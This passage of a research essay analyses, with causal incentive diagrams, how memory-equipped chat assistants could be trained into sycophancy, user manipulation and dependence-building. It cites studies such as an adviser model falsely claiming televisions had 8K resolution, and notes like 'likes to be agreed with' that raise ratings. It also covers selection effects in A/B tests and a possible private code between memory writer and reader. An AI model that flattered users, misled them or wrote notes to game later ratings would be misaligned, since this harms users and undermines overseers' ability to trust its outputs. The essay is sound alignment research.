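The path now ends at the critic's input, so the assistant gains from raising the critic's prediction at the start of Friday's conversation. For example, if users whose notes mention enthusiasm for the assistant have tended to give high ratings, the critic will probably predict a high rating for any user with such a note. Writing that note about everyone would then raise $G_1$ even if it did not improve Friday's actual rating. Reinforcement learning code normally sets the prediction to zero at the end of an episode, so this arrow exists only if the developer treats a user's successive conversations as one long episode. That may depend on a single setting in the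 training code.

Researchers already train memory writing with later reward. Ke and colleagues built a system called ICML with two trained components. After each user message, a Planner decides whether to save the exchange as a note. Before each reply, a Trigger picks one saved note or none. A large language model writes the reply, and a language model acting as judge scores it. If the reply used a note, its score also goes back to the Planner's decision to save that note, which may lie several conversations in the past. The paper calls this the cross-session truth reward:

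$$r^{\text{truth}}_{\text{past}} = r^{\text{proxy}}_{\text{past}} + \lambda \cdot r^{\text{qual}}_{\text{future}} \cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{note is used}).$$

The first term is a language model's immediate estimate of how informative the exchange was, which gives the Planner something to learn from if the Trigger never picks the note. The second is the later reply's score times a weight $\lambda$ if the Trigger picked the note, and 0 otherwise. On the diagram, the Planner's choice is $W_1$, the later score is $R_2$, and the formula adds arrow 1, from $R_2$ to the total credited to the write. The formula has no discount for delay, so a note first used in the tenth conversation can get as much credit as one first used in the second. In the paper's pseudocode, a note leaves the waiting list after its first use, so later uses add no credit.

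Ke and colleagues tested the system with and without the later credit on three sets of multi-session dialogues. Removing it lowered the score on Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 80.33 to 76.19 on one set and from 59.81 to 58.78 on another, but only from 66.01 to 65.99 on the third. Later credit therefore seems to help, though unevenly. The experiment couldn't test whether a writer would learn to manipulate people, because the users' side came from existing dialogues and no note could change it.

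Because ICML trains the write itself, $W_1$ is now a decision node. Unlike a chat model, the writer sends nothing to the user, so no path from $W_1$ runs through $H_2$, and the writer can affect Friday's conversation only through the store. If the chat model is separate and still earns only $R_1$, it also has no incentive to tell the user "I'll be more supportive from now on" in order to get that recorded.

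This separation disappears when one model writes both the replies and the memory for a shared reward. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read a simulated user's history in chunks, rewrite a memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each chunk, and then answer a query from the memory alone. Each rewrite received the same reward as the final answer. The model answered 55.2% of multiple-choice queries correctly, compared with 53.8% for a version trained to read the full history, and used a sixteenth as many input tokens. The conversations were again fixed text, but a live assistant trained this way would choose both its replies and its notes to increase the later reward.

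Sharing a reward among all earlier writes rewards useless notes that happened to accompany good ones. Fei and colleagues object that it also penalises correct notes for one bad write elsewhere. *Learning to Remember* (2026) has the same weakness, since it gives every memory-writing session the average result of the question-answering sessions in the same run, plus a bonus for valid tool calls. Other designs assign credit more precisely. According to *All-in-One Memory* (2026), the Mem-T system passes the results of later retrievals back to the decisions that built the memory. All of these designs add arrow 1. How reliably they credit the note that earned the reward affects how fast a model learns to use the path, but not whether the path exists.

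### Return visits as a measure of success

A developer could also reward Monday's replies based on whether the user comes back. This completes the path $A_1 \to H_2 \to B \to G_1$, where $H_2$ covers the user's trust and habits when they decide whether to return. The assistant then gains equally whether the user returns because Monday's advice was good or because the assistant stopped halfway through the answer and promised the rest for next time.

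The note isn't on this path, because the assistant reads from memory only after the user has decided to come back. It joins the path if the developer counts visits over a longer period, since a note from Monday can make Friday's chat more pleasant and so make a visit the following week more likely. It also joins the path if the user knows what the assistant has stored and returns because "it already knows me", which would require an arrow from $W_1$ to $H_2$.

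OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also wrote that it cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

This doesn't establish the arrow from $B$ to $G_1$. A company metric becomes a training reward only when the developer uses it to update the model's weights, and OpenAI does not say that it does this with return visits. The metric might only appear in a weekly report, or it might help decide which model to release. Using it to choose releases can favour models that bring people back, even if the reward doesn't change.

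A developer can aim for return visits without training on them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted people to return to the Chai app, where users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on signals from within a conversation, such as whether the user sent another message or asked for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one that scored highest. When the researchers split new users into two groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days, they found that the system raised retention by more than 30%.

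That design used return visits for evaluation and took its training labels from within one conversation. Irvine and colleagues explain that measuring retention takes a lot of resources, because the same users have to stay with the same chatbot for the whole period. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chat model on heart reactions, warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention, but that correlation adds no arrow to the diagram, because the reward still depends only on one reply and the chat before it.

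Their results also show why a developer might want to reward return visits. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one trained hardest sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Rewarding return visits would discourage such abrupt endings, and Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they want to explore. But it would also put $H_2$ on a path to reward, along with everything that makes people come back, including dependence.

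### A rating given after the next conversation

Suppose the app waits until Saturday to ask how useful Monday's conversation was. $R_1$ is still, by name, the reward for conversation 1, and the developer still credits it only to Monday's replies. But the user now answers with Friday's conversation in mind, so $F_1$ gains arrows from $H_2$, $A_2$ and $X_2$. One of the completed paths is

$$A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to C_2 \to A_2 \to F_1 \to R_1.$$

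Suppose the user presents the business plan to investors on Thursday and they turn it down. On Friday, the assistant could explain what was wrong with the plan, or it could say that Monday's advice was sound and the investors were short-sighted. The second reply may well lead the user to rate Monday's conversation higher on Saturday. On Monday, the assistant therefore has an incentive to leave a note that makes such a reply more likely. A developer who checks only how the reward is defined, and not when the app asks for the rating, would miss this incentive.

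There is still a good case for late ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise simulated shoppers. Each customer chose among three products whose full details only the adviser could see. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without a required feature was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best buy was worth 1.

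When the simulated customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the true value of their purchases below zero. One model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice, satisfaction and true value rose together. The models were small and are now old, but a study with human participants also found that delaying the ratings in this way improved both outcomes and satisfaction.

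Their method provides this hindsight without the cross-conversation path. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, and the customer then rates the adviser without talking to it again. The adviser can still influence the decision, but the facts that determine the outcome (such as whether the television has 8K resolution) don't depend on what it said, so it has no incentive to distort them. In the diagram, $F_1$ gains an arrow from a simulated outcome and none from $A_2$ or $X_2$. In the business plan example, the evaluator would learn how the investors reacted but would never read Friday's consoling chat.

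### A grader that reads the store

The developer can inspect the store as soon as Monday's conversation ends and base Monday's reward on what it contains. This adds the arrow $M_2 \to R_1$ and completes the path $A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to R_1$, so the assistant gains from having the right content in the store. Friday's memory read, replies and rating are not on this path, so the assistant has no control incentive over them. The note may still affect all of them, but only after the grader has scored Monday's conversation.

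Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, used this design to train a small model to write memories. Before training, a stronger model wrote five questions with reference answers for each conversation, some of which also drew on earlier ones. After the trained model had updated the store, a fixed language model answered the questions from it, and a judge marked the answers. The reward was

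$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}] \cdot r^{\text{task}} \cdot (1 - \lambda \ell),$$

where $r^{\text{task}}$ is the share of correct answers. The first factor is 0 if the write is malformed, and $\ell$ is a length penalty with weight $\lambda$. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long dialogues, the trained model's notes supported 84.23% correct answers. A version that had only imitated a stronger model's notes reached 81.74%.

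The study also helps explain why developers like this edge. When the researchers gave the question-based reward for only one conversation in eight, accuracy dropped to 80.92%, worse than with imitation alone. A reward that arrives after every conversation is much easier to learn from than one that arrives at the end of a long series.

In *DeltaMem* (2026), 80% of the reward depends on the state of the store after the conversation, which again adds $M_2 \to R_1$. *CMI-Mem* (2026) combines two scores. The first measures how much information about the conversation each new note contains beyond what the store already held, which adds $W_1 \to R_1$. The second is a question-answering score, which most likely adds $M_2 \to R_1$.

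The timing of the inspection matters here too. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained a model to process a long series of text chunks and update the store after each. Their grader looked only at the final store. With its terms renamed for clarity, the reward for the writes at step $t$ was

$$r_t = r_{\text{answers}} + r_{\text{format},t} + \beta\, r_{\text{short}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{content},t}.$$

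Here $r_{\text{answers}}$ is the accuracy of a fixed question-answering system that reads the final store, and $r_{\text{short}}$ rewards a compact store. Both terms are the same for every write. The other two terms score the writes at step $t$, one for correct format and the other for sensible content as judged by another language model. $\gamma$ is a weight, not a discount factor. The trained model's average performance across seven validation datasets was 0.642, compared with 0.389 before training.

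On the two-day diagram, this design needs another node, $M_3$, for the store after Friday's conversation, and a new arrow, $M_3 \to R_1$. Monday's note can affect $M_3$ by remaining in the store or by changing what the assistant reads, and therefore writes, on Friday. The second route puts $C_2$ and Friday's decisions on a path to Monday's reward. The incentive stays out of Friday's conversation only if the grader reads the store before that conversation.

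Fei and colleagues, at Tencent, combined the two kinds of credit. Their system splits conversations into chunks of about ten turns and trains on up to five consecutive chunks at a time, which may come from different conversations. The score for the writes at chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = \text{recall}_t + 2\,\text{later}_t - 0.3\,\text{growth}_t.$$

The first term measures whether the store can answer questions about that chunk. The second measures how much of chunk $t$'s information appears in the answers to questions that draw on several chunks. The third penalises a store that grows too fast. The system asks all the questions only after writing all the chunks in the group, so a fact stored on Monday adds to the score only if it is still in the store after Friday's edits.

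The full formula also contains a discount factor that would add the recall scores of later chunks, but the researchers set it to 0. An auditor who checked only the discount factor would therefore miss the cross-conversation credit that the second term provides. This credit stops at the edge of the group, so a mistake made before the group can't be penalised directly. The finished model averaged 55.49% on a set of memory benchmarks, compared with 47.66% for the starting model, but the researchers did not test how much of the gain came from cross-chunk credit.

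Wang et al. and Fei et al. both kept the question-answering model fixed during training. If it were trained too, its answers might improve because it got better at reading the same poor notes. Keeping the reader fixed also makes the incentive easier to interpret, because the writer and reader can't develop a private code together.

All these writers processed existing text, so they could raise their scores only by writing differently. If the model also conducted the chat, the diagram would have another path, $A_1 \to X_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to R_1$. The model could then steer users towards subjects that are easy to record, or ask for personal details that users had no need to share, because a store full of clear facts would score well.

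### A note the user sees during the chat

ChatGPT notifies users when it updates its saved memories. If the notice appears before the user finishes chatting or rates the conversation, the note can affect Monday's rating.

An arrow $W_1 \to X_1$ would represent this, but the graph already has $X_1 \to W_1$, and the two would form a cycle. The solution is to split the write. $V_1$ is the part that the user sees during the chat, with arrows from $A_1$ and into $X_1$ and $M_2$. $W_1$ is whatever the system writes afterwards. The completed path is

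$$A_1 \to V_1 \to X_1 \to F_1 \to R_1.$$

(To show a visible note that responds to something the user said earlier in the same chat, the analyst would need one decision node per reply.)

The assistant gains from showing notes that users like to see. "Is a talented entrepreneur" would probably please the owner of the business plan more than "underestimates costs", even if the second would be more useful on Friday. Neither the store, $M_2$, nor anything the system writes after the rating is on the path, so the incentive concerns only Monday's rating. But the flattering note stays in the store, and its effect on Friday is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

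A visible memory is still useful to the user. Jiang and colleagues argue for a memory in plain language, so that people can inspect it, correct misunderstandings and guide how the assistant adapts to them. If users do this after rating Monday's conversation and before the next one, their reactions come too late to affect $R_1$, so the extra incentive doesn't arise.

### Wanted and unwanted control

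Storing a nut allergy can raise Friday's rating by preventing a dangerous recipe, and storing "likes to be agreed with" can raise it by preventing unwelcome criticism. If the developer credits Friday's reward to Monday, both effects follow the same path, $A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to C_2 \to A_2 \to F_2 \to R_2 \to G_1$. The criterion doesn't distinguish between them because each node stands for a whole variable, such as "the memory write", whatever the write contains. The two incentives might even be the same size.

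The research systems contain many examples of wanted control. Jiang and colleagues' model wrote a memory that a user enjoys being outdoors in spring but avoids grassy or flower-heavy places because of a mild pollen allergy. In an example from Ke and colleagues, a vegetarian user rejects a cold salad, the Planner stores a preference for hot and spicy food, and the system later recommends spicy tofu.

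That last example also shows how similar the two kinds are. The system detected a rejection, stored what the user would have preferred and did better next time. If the user rejected criticism, the same process would store "likes to be agreed with". A person can see that indulging a taste for chilli is harmless while indulging a taste for agreement may not be, but the truth reward has no term for this difference.

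The note's content isn't always enough to tell whether storing it was a good idea, because that depends on how Friday's assistant will use it. "Finds criticism hard to take" could help that assistant deliver bad news tactfully or lead it to withhold the news.

An analyst can show the difference by adding a node $S_2$ for how well Friday's replies serve the user, with the arrows $A_2 \to S_2 \to F_2$. The direct arrow $A_2 \to F_2$ then represents replies that please the user without helping. The allergy note raises the rating mostly through $S_2$, and the flattery note mostly through the direct arrow. The graph still admits both because each note reaches Friday's replies through the same memory read, but the analyst can now ask how much of a note's benefit would remain if the rating depended only on $S_2$. Answering this requires a measure of $S_2$ other than the user's approval. Liang and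 colleagues had one because they had defined what each simulated customer needed. For advice on a real business plan, such a measure may not be available for years, if ever.

A grader that reads the store is a partial solution, because it can reward useful facts without rewarding Friday's approval. How well this works depends largely on the grader's questions. For example, a store containing "likes to be agreed with" correctly answers "How does this user like to receive feedback?" Fei and colleagues include trap questions, which lower the score if the store contains things that don't belong there, but their examples are clutter such as greetings, vague praise and generic remarks by the assistant. None of their eight types of question about individual chunks tests whether a note mainly helps the assistant please the user.

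## How training and model selection can link conversations

All the additions in the last section changed what counts towards Monday's replies. Even without them, a developer can end up with an assistant that prepares on Monday for Friday's rating, because training produces a single policy rather than choosing Monday's and Friday's replies separately, and the product uses that policy in every conversation.

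### The policy as the decision

The solubility test used a policy node for each day, $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$. If the same model answers on both days, the two nodes merge into one, $\Pi$. We can make $\Pi$ the only decision and turn $A_1$ and $A_2$ into chance nodes, since the policy and the model's inputs now determine the replies. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both utilities, each still the score for one conversation. The drawing shows only the part of the graph that matters here.

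```
[Π]--------------------------------------.
 |                                       v
 '-->(A_1)-->(W_1)-->(M_2)-->(C_2)---->(A_2)-->(F_2)--><R_2>
       |
       '---->(F_1)--><R_1>
```

A directed path now runs from the decision through Monday's note to a utility:

$$\Pi \to A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to C_2 \to A_2 \to F_2 \to R_2.$$

The graph therefore admits a control incentive on the note and on the user's state on Friday. Of the other 17 nodes, only the four that come before Monday's replies ($M_1$, $H_1$, $Q_1$ and $C_1$) have no control incentive.

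This result is consistent with the earlier one, that per-conversation reward gives no reason to store "likes to be agreed with", because the two graphs describe different ways of choosing a policy. The earlier graph applies to a process that adjusts Monday's replies using Monday's rating and Friday's replies using Friday's, while the new one applies to a process that tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the best average rating. Developers use both, often on the same model.

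### What per-conversation training leaves out

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid Q_t, C_t)$ for the probability that a model with those weights gives the replies $A_t$ after reading $Q_t$ and $C_t$. Over $T$ conversations with a user, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big].$$

A policy gradient method raises $J$ by making small changes to the weights in the direction of its gradient, which is

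$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_s \mid Q_s, C_s)\,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_s \mid Q_s, C_s)$ is the change in weights that makes the replies in conversation $s$ more likely. Each term multiplies that change by the reward from conversation $t$, so it reinforces the replies in one conversation according to the rating in the same or a later one. The inner sum stops at $t$ because replies can't affect the rating of an earlier conversation, and those terms average zero. For Monday and Friday, the possible pairs are:

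| | Monday's reward, $R_1$ | Friday's reward, $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's replies, $A_1$ | Kept | Dropped |
| Friday's replies, $A_2$ | Zero on average | Kept |

Per-conversation training keeps only the terms where $s = t$ and drops the cross-conversation credit. The dropped terms soon outnumber the kept ones as a user has more conversations. A user with 50 conversations contributes 50 kept terms and 1,225 dropped ones, though many of the dropped terms will be close to zero because most conversations have little effect on much later ones.

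Without these terms, training improves Friday's replies while treating Friday's notes as fixed. The new weights also change what the assistant does on Mondays, and therefore the notes, but the update has no term for this effect. Training can therefore settle on a policy that does as well as possible with the notes it is given, even though a different policy would leave better notes and earn a higher average reward.

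*Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, raises a doubt about this. In its example, an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's earns 10 or 11 points, far more than expected. Training reinforces actions that do better than expected, so it might reinforce the generosity that led to the good day. Carlsmith thinks agents trained with ordinary policy gradients learn to be selfish here, but remains unsure about this worry.

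On a good day, both actions earn 10 extra points. The agent chooses between them without knowing what kind of day it is, so the extra points reinforce each action in proportion to how often the policy already takes it. In the formula, these effects cancel on average, leaving only the selfish action's 1-point advantage. This argument requires the actions in the training data to come from the current policy, so it can fail if the developer mixes in old data from other policies.

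### A game against one's past self

Training and model selection can reintroduce the cross-conversation terms. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, as an assistant does when its notes change what it later reads.

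In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. So if a flattering note would raise Friday's rating, an incentive to write it is present under any training method, but per-conversation training hides it.

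Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 1/2 more reward now than cooperating, but it lowers the agent's reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the training to count only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent is giving up current reward for future reward, which its training was meant to exclude.

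If the agent in this game cooperates with probability $p$, its average reward is $(p-1)/2$, so the gradient with respect to $p$ is 1/2. This gradient is the sum of a kept part, −1/2, for the reward lost immediately by cooperating, and a dropped part, +1, for the reward gained at the next step. Training on the kept part alone lowers $p$, although the full gradient would raise it.

The game corresponds to the assistant as follows.

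| In the test | In the assistant |
|---|---|
| One move | One conversation |
| The previous move | What the last conversation left in the memory store and in the user |
| Defecting | Getting the best rating available today |
| Cooperating | Giving up some of today's rating to leave notes or goodwill that raise the next one |
| Ignoring future reward | Per-conversation reward |
| One learner | One candidate model |
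| One copy of the game | A user, together with their memory store |

For example, an assistant might interrupt its help with the business plan to ask how much criticism the user likes. The question mildly annoys the user and lowers Monday's rating, but the answer goes into the store and raises Friday's rating.

Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with an ordinary policy gradient method that ignored future reward. These agents almost always defected, as the formula predicts. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained with the same method, which ignored future reward.

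With large populations, the agents now often learned to cooperate. Larger populations made this more likely because they are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator whose copies can spread. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also made it more likely, because they allowed more rounds of selection.

A similar test gave the same result for supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners learned to guess 0 under ordinary training, while population-based training often produced learners that accepted a worse score at the current step to make the next one easier.

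Selection compares learners by the reward they actually receive, and part of that reward comes from their own earlier moves. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, because its previous move was still to cooperate, so selection copies it to a second game. The copy also earns 1/2 at first, while the original now earns −1/2 because its previous move was to defect. Soon both defectors earn −1/2, and the cooperators, who still earn 0, have the advantage again.

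### When a policy inherits its own results

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, and so never used rewards from a longer period. This result needs a separate explanation, and the researchers proposed that selection was also responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperators tend to be in good situations, and a learning method can mistake this for evidence that cooperating increases reward.

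Further experiments tested both explanations. One replaced the selection step with a policy gradient that maximised the total reward over a period of one or more steps. This produced cooperation only when the period was longer than one step, so a longer period is enough without selection. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. This method had no population or selection and ignored future reward, but in three of five runs the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

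An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a phase where it cooperates on 95% of moves and half in a phase where it defects on 95%. The rewards in the game then give these averages:

| | Average reward when it defects | Average reward when it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating phase | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mostly defecting phase | −0.45 | −0.95 |
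| Both phases pooled | −0.405 | −0.095 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in each phase, but cooperating looks better when the agent pools the phases. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because nearly all the agent's cooperative moves come from the phase when its previous move was usually cooperative too.

The Q-learning result is fragile. Ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included the first five. The researchers had given these agents a favourable starting state and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. Once agents learned to cooperate, though, they could continue for 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that agents can learn to pursue future reward even when their training method is designed to ignore it, but not that this is common.

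For the assistant, the danger arises when a developer pools ratings from several model versions. Suppose one version tends to open with warm reassurance and also leaves notes that make later conversations go well. Its reassuring replies will get high ratings, partly because of the notes. A reward model or critic that is given the replies but not the notes will overestimate how much the reassurance contributed, and training will favour reassurance as a result.

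Including the memory read in the context removes part of this error. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma test saw nothing before it moved. If it had seen its previous move, it could have kept separate estimates for having cooperated and having defected, and defecting would have scored higher in both cases. Similarly, a critic that takes $C_2$ as input can compare replies given to users with the same notes.

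The user's state is harder to account for. The version of the assistant that answered on Monday also affected the user's mood on Friday, and the critic doesn't observe that effect. As in the insoluble diagram, the critic would need the full record of Monday's conversation to account for it.

Some training methods avoid the problem when they update the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to one prompt and compares their scores with each other, so all the replies start from the same situation. But if the scores come from a reward model trained on pooled ratings, they can still contain the error.

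### Choosing between whole models

Showing the model its notes does nothing to stop selection between models. Selection doesn't need to estimate what a reply is worth, since it only compares the average results of one model with those of another. For two models whose weights differ by a small amount $\delta$, the difference in average reward is roughly

$$J(\theta + \delta) - J(\theta) \approx \delta \cdot (g_{\text{kept}} + g_{\text{dropped}}),$$

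where $g_{\text{kept}}$ and $g_{\text{dropped}}$ are the parts of the gradient that come from the kept and dropped terms. Keeping the better model therefore rewards the effects that per-conversation training ignores.

Developers use A/B tests to select models. They give one group of users the new model and another group the current one, then compare the results, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If each user stays with one model during the test, the model's behavior on Monday can improve its results on Friday.

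*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's reinforcement learning there rewards single responses rather than whole conversations. The model writes the next response to a fixed piece of conversation, and only that response is scored. The model gets no direct credit for what the user does later in the same chat or in later chats.

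But the team then ran a seven-day A/B test for every model update, assigning users to models at random and measuring the breadth and depth of their engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all. If something a character says on Monday brings the user back on Friday, breadth rises, so the test captures an effect on return visits that the reward leaves out.

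The winner of one test also affected the candidates Meta trained for the next. Meta tested promising changes to its training recipe in the same way, and it switched to a form of GRPO because that gave better engagement than its previous method. It also built new training data from recent user traffic, which earlier releases had helped to shape.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents the general point as a causal graph, in which a tendency spreads if the behaviour it produces causes it to survive into the deployed system. Reward is one cause of survival, but it does not fully explain which tendencies survive once developers also compare versions of the model on evaluations outside training.

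The length of an A/B test also affects what it measures. On the first day, both groups' memory stores contain notes from the current model, because everyone used that model before the test. A short test therefore mostly measures how well the new model uses those notes. Like the defector among the five agents, a model that uses up its users' goodwill can do well for a few days before its results get worse.

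Carlsmith thinks that outer layers of selection may be much weaker than gradient descent. One reason to agree is that a yes-or-no release decision provides at most one bit of information about which behaviour to favour, so even dozens of tests provide only dozens of bits. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model using a huge number of individually scored replies. Selection is also limited to the behaviours that candidates already show, so an A/B test can't favour a different kind of note if every candidate leaves the same kind.

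Weak selection pressure can still affect behavior when training doesn't push against it. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward by 1/2 at every step, so training discouraged it. Krueger and colleagues also describe a variant in which cooperating doesn't lower immediate reward. Many of the notes an assistant could leave in memory probably don't affect its current reward either, so even a slight preference from selection could decide which one it leaves. An assistant is therefore more likely to learn ways of influencing later conversations that reduce its current reward little or not at all than ways that reduce it substantially.

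### Moving users between models

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner plays in that copy next, so cooperating no longer improves the learner's own standing. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it stopped all the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. It worked less well with only ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Perhaps in a population this small, the next learner is often a copy of the previous one, so cooperating still benefits the cooperator's copies.

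For the assistant, this would mean giving a user a different candidate model in each conversation while the memory store stays with the user. One model writes Monday's note, and another reads it on Friday and gets the rating. Picking the model at random each time is better than rotating. If two models take turns, the first also handles the third conversation and can benefit from its own notes. With a random choice, both models are used with the same mix of user histories, so good earlier notes raise both averages equally.

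Google has run experiments of this kind on search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) compares two groups of users who see the same new version of the ads on a given day. One group has seen it every day, while Google draws the other afresh each day from people who normally see the old version. Any difference between the groups must come from their past exposure, which corresponds to the dropped part of the gradient.

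The long studies found that poor ads make people less willing to click on ads in future, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile interface by about half over two years as a result. Short tests might miss this effect and make showing more ads look more profitable. A developer who reassigns users in every conversation would similarly fail to notice that a model slowly loses its users' trust or fills their memory stores with bad notes.

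Context swapping failed in a simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster, but also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't benefit from changing users' interests. Swapping made no significant difference to the drift. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the environment having become different from one another, so that what worked in one might not work in the next.

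*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reran this experiment with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed the drift at first, because constant change made learning harder. But it also kept learners from overfitting to one group of users, which eventually made them more accurate and caused more drift. According to the paper, the incentive is weaker but still present because learners return to each environment after a fixed number of steps. The paper's own method selected learners by scoring them as if they had not changed users' interests. This reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always grow more interested in what they see.

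An assistant could have the same difficulty. If several models take turns writing to one store, each has to use notes written in the others' styles. The best way to use one user's store also may not suit another's.

None of these experiments used a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the original researchers, suggests fine-tuning a language model on the prisoner's dilemma game and rewarding only the current move. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model might cooperate by imitating cooperative people in its training text, or defect because that text included the paper and the model recognises the test. No results from such an experiment appear to be public.

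### Notes that survive because they work

Selection can also act on the notes while the model stays the same. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem gave a model with frozen weights an external memory and let it learn from feedback as it handled customer requests at a simulated bank. After each conversation, the model found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for similar cases. In later conversations it could search for such rules, and afterwards report whether the ones it found had been useful. The memory system used these reports in ranking rules for future searches, and it pruned rules that had decayed.

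The store began empty, and the model attempted each of 97 tasks four times. When it received only a success-or-failure verdict, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The diagram now has an arrow from feedback to the next store, $F_2 \to M_3$. This gives the assistant no reason to produce a particular note through Monday's replies, because no path leads back to $R_1$. But the store still shifts toward notes that lead to higher feedback. Similarly, if the hotel manager kept only the logbook pages that led to good tips, the logbook would be full of entries that bring in tips after a few months, even though the receptionists had no more reason than before to write useful ones.

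Tablan and colleagues judged success by whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state, so a rule couldn't be kept just because it led to flattery. If a chat assistant used thumbs-up ratings instead, the memory "likes to be agreed with" could lead to a good rating on Friday, move up the ranking and appear in more conversations. Per-conversation reward doesn't prevent this, because no training takes place.

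Replacing a sycophantic model may not undo all the damage either, if the developer keeps its notes. The researchers also gave each model the store that the other had built. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points over its score without memory, and Claude's by 6.6. Good notes can therefore still help after a different model takes over, and bad ones can presumably still do harm.

### Which episode training rewards

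Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit the designer finds natural and rewards, such as one interaction between a chatbot and a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about the results of its actions. Its length depends on how training works, and the designer can be wrong about it. The assistant's intuitive episode is always one conversation, but the length of its incentivised episode varies.

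| Process | How far ahead results can matter |
|---|---|
| Per-conversation policy gradient | To the end of the conversation |
| Seven-day A/B test in which each user keeps one model | Up to a week |
| A/B test that picks a model at random for each conversation | To the end of the conversation |
| Ranking notes by feedback | To any later conversation that uses the note |

The last row stretches the definition, because the ranking puts pressure on the notes and not on the model's weights.

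Some researchers make the incentivised episode longer on purpose. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), an agent attempts the same task several times with the full transcript of its earlier attempts in context. The researchers call each attempt an episode, but the agent is trained to use early attempts to do better in later ones.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the incentivised episode is hard to define precisely, particularly when a reward depends on predictions. If a grader scores Monday's conversation by predicting Friday's rating from the note, Carlsmith's definition leaves Friday outside the episode, because nothing that happens on Friday affects the score. The diagram likewise admits no control incentive on Friday's rating, but it does admit one on the note, because the grader reads it.

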